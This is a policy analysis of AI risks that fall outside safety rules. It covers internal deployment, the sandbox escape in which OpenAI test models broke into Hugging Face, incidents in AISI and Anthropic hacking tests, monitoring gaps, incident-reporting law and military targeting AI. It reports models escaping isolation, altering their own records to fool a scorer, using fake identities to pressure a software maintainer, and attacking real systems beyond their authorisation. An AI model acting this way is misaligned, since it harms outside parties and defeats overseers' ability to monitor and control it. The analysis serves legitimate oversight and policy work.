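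Stix and colleagues calculate how fast this could go. They assume that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, so that after *t* years a developer gets 3^*t* times as much from the same computing power. They then suppose that an internal model raises the yearly gain to ninefold. Solving 9^*t* = 3 gives *t* = 0.5, so the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because nine is three squared, research would go twice as fast. The ninefold figure is an assumption, so the calculation shows how quickly outsiders could fall behind if it were right, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

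In the other scenario, a company or a few of its executives could use a very capable internal model to gain economic and political power, and in the extreme case to overthrow a government. Coups normally need many accomplices, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but AI systems could do much of their work. If the company's advantage came from better software, outsiders watching for large purchases of computer chips would not notice it. Stix and colleagues thought there might be no visible warning.

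### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. They found that about 700 agents had taken part, mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

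This happened during a test, so it was arguably not even internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making a system available for the developer's own use. Many rules cover testing even less than internal deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

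OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. It later found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test. So the public version would behave this way far less often than the models in the incident.

The gap in monitoring is harder to justify, since developers can monitor a test without lowering the model's score. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, the activities OpenAI considered riskiest. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitors "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". The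 tests that led to the break-in were not monitored this way.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, adds that spotting misbehaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. A monitor that catches everything may still fail if it raises so many false alarms that staff stop taking its alerts seriously.

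### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Wider monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI staff had already seen signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to stop.

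The agents' activity then caused an outage on July 4. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on July 7, but the people leading the response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. The worst of the break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. So the failure lay partly in which runs OpenAI monitored and partly in how its staff responded to the warnings they received.

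Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data were affected. OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems on July 19, found evidence on July 20 that its models were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI found that its models had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's first public report on the incident, OpenAI (2026), the models also used four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers'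 data.

Parts of this resemble the loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, much as Stix and colleagues had imagined. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, although METR and Redwood found that they did so mainly to fool the scoring program. But the models were not automating OpenAI's research, and some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. The prediction that there might be no visible warning did not hold, because an outside company noticed the attack first.

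### Whether anyone had to report it

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that this incident may not have counted. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

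Their article appeared in July, before most of the details were public. The later finding that agents had altered their own records makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. It is still difficult to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, though OpenAI itself has called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which covers tests designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

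Küsters argues that the EU's AI Act probably didn't require a report either, because the Act has an exclusion for testing and its duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. This reasoning fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies may report incidents anyway. OpenAI filed an EU report about a separate incident involving a German wiki, although TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* could not establish which duty the report fell under. American officials have used more general powers to respond to the Hugging Face incident. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But officials can use such powers only after they learn of an incident,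 and they learned of this one because the two companies chose to make it public.

### Similar incidents in other tests

The UK's AISI had a comparable failure in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

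AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and admits it did not revisit that choice quickly enough as models improved. Some of its instructions also misled the models into treating the task as impossible to finish within its limits. These instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI cautions that its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses these models. They may be closer to how some organisations use them, though. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited users without the safety classifiers built into its public model.

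The news from OpenAI soon prompted other developers to report incidents of their own. Anthropic has disclosed four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

These incidents caused real but limited harm. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

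Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. It changed its view after examining the records more closely. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

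Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The table compares the conditions in the other cases, and the last column gives the longest approximate delay before the testing organisation discovered what its models had done.

| Tests by | Internet access | Safeguards against hacking | How the organisation found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the models got around the block | Reduced on purpose | Internal security alert | One week after the break-in |
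| AISI | Allowed on purpose | Off on purpose | Internal security alert | Three days |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Off on purpose | Later searches of its records | Seven months |

Only OpenAI's models had to break out of their environment to reach the internet. In the other cases, a working block on internet access would probably have prevented the incident, as Anthropic says of its own. But blocking access would make some tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. AISI therefore has not ruled out internet access, but plans to control it more finely and justify it each time.

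### How OpenAI extended its rules

After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model and temporarily halted many research activities in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. On August 7 it announced it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

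On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a broader, two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. The existing framework deserves some credit because its rule for Critical models applied to Astra before release.

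Anthropic did not follow with a pause. It said that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's later findings about Mythos 5 make that claim look too confident, at least for tests with the safeguards off. The company has since added live monitors that can block dangerous actions, and set requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

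OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and it helps explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything before.

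OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On June 27, staff had connected the alert to real activity by the agents but let the test continue.

The wider monitoring does not have to cover tests of models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet one of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a considerably older model. Monitors can also miss incidents. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they wrongly classified the setting as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. A different set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

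OpenAI also acknowledged that weaknesses in its response to early warning signs contributed to the incident. It is introducing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under the new security controls, while other work still needed upgrades.

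OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment.

Even a strict review before internal use would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the attack happened during testing, which has to come before the review. At that stage, safety depends on isolation, monitoring and staff being willing to stop a test. OpenAI set the new requirements itself, so it can change them, and they don't bind other developers.

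### Near misses in a selected sample

These incidents can reasonably be called severe near misses. Without anyone instructing them to, models entered the live systems of companies that had no part in the tests, and in several cases luck or one alert person limited the damage. Anthropic's research model stopped during one incident, but when Anthropic reran parts of it, the model continued attacking most of the time. AISI also found a narrow margin between failure and success in several of its cases. If the models at Hugging Face had aimed to cause damage, or had entered a hospital's network instead, the consequences could have been much worse.

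However, none of the incidents came close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses that California counts as a catastrophe, and the models stayed focused on their exercises. To cause mass harm, a model would also need a reason to pursue it, or a task that happened to lead to it, and enough time before someone stopped it. The incidents are good evidence that models can escape control during tests and harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence for a takeover of a company or a government, which none attempted.

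The rate of such behaviour also varies greatly with the conditions. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The figures are not directly comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted cases of unauthorised access, and Anthropic tested many models. Neither figure can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use by a company's staff, because they mostly don't ask a model to break into computers.

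The disclosed incidents are also a selected sample. This behaviour is most likely to appear in hacking tests with safeguards off, and after July companies also searched those tests most closely. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious as the first four. This is somewhat reassuring about the rest of its internal work, although the search relied partly on Claude to judge 9.2 million records flagged by an initial scan.

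Other companies may have found incidents and not disclosed them, or may never have looked. In July, KQED pointed out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta reported an incident within weeks. The oldest of Anthropic's incidents dates from January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR's investigation of the other three.

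## Military and national security use

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 156 people. That is about three times the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk in California's AI law. The US military used AI software to help choose targets that day, but the Pentagon has not published its findings on whether the software contributed to the mistake.

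Civilian AI laws mostly exclude military and national security use. Armed forces must still follow other rules, but most of these concern weapons and the people who fire them, not the software that helps people decide what to attack.

### Rules that armed forces must follow

The law of armed conflict, which includes the Geneva Conventions, applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking that a target is what they think it is. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cheverton (2025) notes that this law, rather than domestic legislation, governs AI in military operations.

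A commander can't escape responsibility by blaming a program. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). But the law sets no standard of accuracy for targeting software. Countries that joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. The United States never ratified that protocol but does similar reviews under its own policy. None of these countries has to publish the results.

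The Pentagon also has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

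The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much human judgment is appropriate. It expressly excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the directive covers the missile the officer then fires.

Armed forces also test the products they buy. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says that European defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This suggests that military AI has some oversight.

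A procurement test mainly shows whether a product does what the buyer ordered. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. So a targeting program could pass every test and still be unable to detect that a building has become a school.

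### The Minab school strike

At least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to the Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

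The causes are less certain, because what the public knows about them comes mostly from unnamed officials. On March 11 the New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to the reported findings, the strike was based on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), took this as evidence of a failure to take all feasible precautions. By early July the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Later that month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls in Congress to publish them, but they were still unreleased on November 26.

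CNN's sources said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets, according to CNN's text as carried by the broadcaster KEYT.

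Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter strongly critical of the administration, summarises the sequence it described:

1. US databases listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base by about 2017.
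2. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.
3. The Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at the command running the war shrank from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
4. Staff used the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from the data company Palantir, to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school.

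Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. This suggests that software could have provided the check that some staff wrongly thought they had. It isn't an admission of fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident they didn't cause.

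Claude's role is even less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final decision. Neither statement shows how much that person relied on the software.

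IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and Erfan's newsletter both say the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, but the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. The reported review listed AI as one of several factors, along with old intelligence and staff cuts.

If the press accounts are right, the original error had been in the databases for years and did not come from AI. AI most plausibly contributed by speeding up targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so staff had far less time than usual to check each one. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery was common in operations, but that the first image and intelligence were only a starting point for investigating a target. A directive requiring a human decision would do little to prevent such errors, because the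 human may approve the strike without time to find the mistake.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Where the law does not address military use, a company can restrict it through its contracts and usage policy. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which had awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

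There are good arguments for both positions. Elected governments and courts are supposed to decide what an army may do, and commanders can't easily plan around a tool if its maker may object in the middle of a war. But a lawful use can still be unsafe, particularly when legislators haven't yet written rules for the technology, and a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails.

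After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors for Pentagon work. The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two supply chain risk designations against Anthropic as "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge found that Anthropic's products did not meaningfully threaten national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label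 on Anthropic*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. Anthropic disagreed with the appeal ruling and was considering further review.

The dispute shows that a usage policy is a weak substitute for law. The government can switch to a supplier that asks for fewer assurances, and a company that refuses may lose more than one contract. Such a policy is also hard to enforce. If Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part in a widely reported strike, it would probably struggle to detect an ordinary breach of its terms.

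Anthropic's conditions might not have prevented the Minab strike even if they had been accepted in full. On the reported facts, people approved the target, so the weapon was not fully autonomous, and the strike did not involve domestic surveillance. Anthropic did not seek to forbid software that recommends targets for human approval, but such software is not clearly harmless.

### Safety documents and models made for government

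Companies also make special versions of their models for government customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. That change is sensible for intelligence analysts, but evidence about the public models may not apply to these versions.

The constitution Anthropic uses in training to explain how Claude should behave covers only general-access models. The version published in January 2026 says that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Readers therefore can't tell from the constitution which of its principles, such as its firm rules for especially high-stakes cases, Anthropic applies to a model for government use.

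Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may leave another gap. Its Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and a model that only an intelligence agency can use doesn't clearly belong to either category. Anthropic could still assess such a model, and government testers might do so in secret.

California's law may cover such a model more clearly, because a government customer seems to count as a third party under the law's definition of deployment. The developer would then have to publish a report on a new frontier model, but could redact parts to protect national security.

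The most useful document for outsiders would be a system card that compares a model's government version with its public one. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that changing only the safeguards can greatly alter how often a model refuses. A government version could refuse far less often than the public one, and readers of the public card would not know.

### Movement between military and civilian use

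The law separates civilian from military AI, but a developer can train one general-purpose model and sell it to hospitals, banks and armies. Some evidence from civilian tests should apply to military use, because the model's knowledge and reasoning ability are much the same in both. However, the model may behave differently with military tools and instructions, as some models did inside the scientific scaffolds that Lee and colleagues tested.

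The EU's AI Act applies to military systems only once they are put to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that assessing them at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model. Part of the training data may be classified.

Besliu gives examples of companies whose military technology has possible civilian uses. The Spanish company Indra leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project on managing cyber incidents across military networks, and sells a product for both defence and civil infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt has developed computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft electronics, but says it has not deployed them for civilian purposes. These cases show that moving military technology into civilian use is technically and commercially plausible, but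 not that an unsafe military model has harmed civilians this way.

The EU would have trouble keeping track of these systems. The European Commission told Besliu that its defence fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU institution tracks the resulting AI systems after a project ends, whereas the Pentagon has a central office that oversees its systems from development through deployment. Gambula attributes the difference to member states' control over their own defence.

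Cheverton argues that civilian rules influence military AI even when they exclude it. If a law makes general-purpose models more expensive or leads developers to withdraw some, armed forces have fewer models to buy. Privacy and copyright rules may limit the data available for training, and limits on police use may shrink the market for surveillance tools that intelligence agencies also want. Courts may apply civilian law to questions of contract or liability outside military operations. Defence agencies could also save money by adopting civilian technical standards and risk assessments.

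Cheverton mainly worries that these effects could hold back defence. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the report. But the same mechanism could improve safety. If a civilian law requires a developer to fix a dangerous fault in a model before release, the military version will probably benefit from the fix. The effect is weaker for safeguards that a developer can switch off for one customer, and it doesn't extend to how an army chooses its targets.

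### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International law could address military use directly, but progress is slow. On November 21, 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, so the eventual rules could be optional.

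Decisions need consensus, which allowed Russia to block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted binding rules, including Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

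The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons were likely to spread in the meantime, because individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them. The law of armed conflict already applies to the use of weapons that could decide to kill, so NPR overstates the gap when it describes them as "unregulated" for the next two years. However, no treaty sets specific limits on their design or specific rules for human control.

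A new instrument might also fail to cover software that supports human decisions. The talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, while Maven reportedly recommends targets to people. Unless the drafters include such software, even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could leave a case like Minab to existing law.

### What secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing

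No public figures show how often military AI makes serious mistakes. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the war's first month. An error rate can't be calculated from the one known disaster among those targets, because the public doesn't know how many of the targets AI recommended, how many recommendations people rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong place.

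The known cases are also a poor sample. Journalists could investigate Minab because the missiles hit a school in a town, leaving witnesses and video. A mistaken strike on an isolated house might never become public, and even if it did, people might not learn that AI was involved. A cyber operation could be harder still to trace. Successful use is secret too, so outsiders can't count the cases in which software detected civilians and prevented an attack.

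NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. People still control these drones remotely, so the figure measures the harm from a type of weapon rather than from decisions made by AI.

Outsiders can't tell whether AI makes disasters more likely than older methods do. In 1988, without using any AI, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on human error. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without it. Lewis says militaries must assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations to know whether the tools make things better or worse.

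Severity is just as uncertain. The Minab strike shows that a single targeting error can kill more than 50 people, but its death toll was far below the million deaths that some researchers use to define a catastrophe. A catastrophe on that scale would probably require a different kind of failure, such as a false warning that starts a nuclear war or a cyberweapon that spreads beyond its target. The strike provides little evidence about how likely either is.

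The Pentagon could reduce some of this ignorance by publishing its report on Minab, with sensitive details removed. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. It could clarify what Maven recommended and what people checked. To estimate how often such errors occur, the Pentagon would also have to review strikes that nobody has complained about.

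## Do exclusions gather the worst risks? Arguments and estimates

Outsiders can't count the serious failures of military AI, and they have almost as little data on models companies use internally and downloaded copies of open-weight models. Judging whether most of the danger lies outside the rules therefore depends partly on arguments and estimates. These suggest that some excluded risks are as severe as the ones companies test for, but they don't establish that most of the total risk is excluded.

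### Why counting incidents cannot settle the question

Suppose safety rules cover one area of AI and leave out another. Each year, the covered area has a 1% chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm, where a unit might be one death, and the excluded area has a 0.1% chance of an accident that does 10,000 units. The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by its size.

| Area | Yearly chance | Harm per accident | Expected yearly harm | Share of accidents | Share of expected harm |
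|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1% | 100 | 1 | 91% | 9% |
| Excluded | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 9% | 91% |

A regulator that halved the covered risk would lower total expected harm from 11 units to 10.5, a cut of less than 5%. Halving the excluded risk would lower it to 6, a cut of 45%.

With the two severities swapped and the chances unchanged, the covered area has an expected harm of 100 units a year and the excluded area has 0.1. The excluded area still accounts for 9% of accidents but only about 0.1% of expected harm, and halving the covered risk cuts total expected harm almost in half.

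Accident counts would look the same in both cases, with about ten covered accidents for every excluded one. But there is roughly a 90% chance that ten years would pass without an accident in either area.

An excluded accident that happens a tenth as often as a covered one must be more than ten times as severe to account for most of the expected harm. Its estimated probability matters just as much. If the true chance in the first example were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the two areas would have equal expected harm. People rarely know the chance of an unprecedented event to within a factor of ten.

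### Whether the reasons for an exclusion go with severity

Drafters mostly leave something out because it is hard to measure, secret, outside their authority or burdensome to control. The selection argument holds that each of these reasons tends to apply more to severe risks, so the worst risks end up concentrated among the exclusions even if nobody intends it.

There is some reason to think that excluding risks that are hard to measure leaves out the worst ones, because the worst events are rare or have never happened and so leave little data. OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, which helped keep nuclear weapons off its list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 expert survey, experts disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and concentration of power, than about risks with one, such as cybercrime. But many mild harms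 are also hard to measure, such as AI's effect on how much people value human creativity.

Of the reasons for excluding something, secrecy is the most closely linked to severity. Governments classify weapons and intelligence work largely because it could do great damage in the wrong hands. But they also classify a lot of routine material, and staff with security clearance may be testing the dangerous parts.

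The limits of a body's authority are not consistently related to how severe the excluded risks are. A treaty unrelated to AI leaves defence to the EU's member states, and this happens to exclude some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* leaves out military use because of its research focus. Leaving a topic out for that reason is not evidence that its risks are large or small.

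Exclusions meant to limit the expense or lost benefits of regulation can leave out either minor or serious risks. California exempts smaller developers from most duties to spare them expense, and their models are usually less capable. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that many of the most useful abilities are closely related to the most dangerous ones. The biological skill that speeds up drug discovery could also help someone make a weapon, so strict rules on the most dangerous abilities would also sacrifice the most benefit.

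The selection argument is a good reason to look for severe risks in secret work and in areas that are hard to test, but a poor reason to expect them behind every exclusion.

### Whether activity moves outside the rules

A rule can also push activity into the area it doesn't cover. An attacker who can't get help from a closed model can download an open one, and a developer can design a model to stay under a legal limit. If this is common, a law could make its own exclusions dangerous, even if they were harmless at first.

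*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can stay under a limit on training computation, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model use far more computation when it answers a question. The last method needs no extra training. None of the legal thresholds the paper compares imposes duties based on the computation a model uses after training.

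There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer holding a model just below a threshold to avoid a law, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no threshold regime has an independent technical way to check whether developers report their computation accurately and disclose every relevant training run. Regulators would also struggle to detect a developer that split its training across reporting boundaries or used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers.

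Developers probably have little reason to evade the rules at present. A large developer above California's limit mainly has to publish documents, follow its own framework and report incidents. Those duties are likely to be a much smaller burden than giving up the abilities its models would gain from more training. Stricter duties would make evasion more attractive.

Models can also fall below a limit without anyone trying to evade it. In their work on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the limit in California and New York. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's limit for systemic risk.

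Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed limit therefore continues to cover the newest models but gradually stops covering models with abilities that were considered alarming a few years earlier. Those abilities may be less dangerous by then if defenders have adapted, but a limit on computation doesn't measure whether they have.

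Researchers can't measure how many attackers have switched to open models either, because nobody records what people do with private copies.

### The case that companies already cover the worst risks

The opposing argument starts from how companies choose which risks their frameworks cover. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks as an extra layer for the most severe risks, on top of the broader policies many developers have for other risks. Companies may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how a model could contribute. Or they may start from a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow.

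When the Forum published its account in June 2025, every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. If the companies chose these areas well, the harms left out are mostly frequent but less severe.

Some of the omissions fit this description. Bengio and colleagues name non-consensual intimate images and unlawful surveillance as two prominent risks that the frameworks emphasize less. Non-consensual images seriously harm many victims, but no single case threatens thousands of lives. Surveillance fits the description less well, because a government that could watch everyone might use that power to prevent any challenge to its rule.

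The argument that frameworks cover the most severe risks is strongest for biological weapons. A new pathogen could kill millions of people, and few of the excluded harms have such a clear path to deaths on that scale. But companies don't always select risks by severity. Stelling and colleagues found that one framework gave no justification for leaving out loss of control and automated AI research, two risks that several competitors consider severe enough to track.

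The selection process also favours risks that people already understand. The Forum says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, but also that developers have limited evidence and must avoid being "overly speculative". That is sensible advice for a company with finite staff, but it means that a severe risk without a precedent or a clear chain of causes may stay off the list until someone works out how it could happen.

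### Harms that build up slowly

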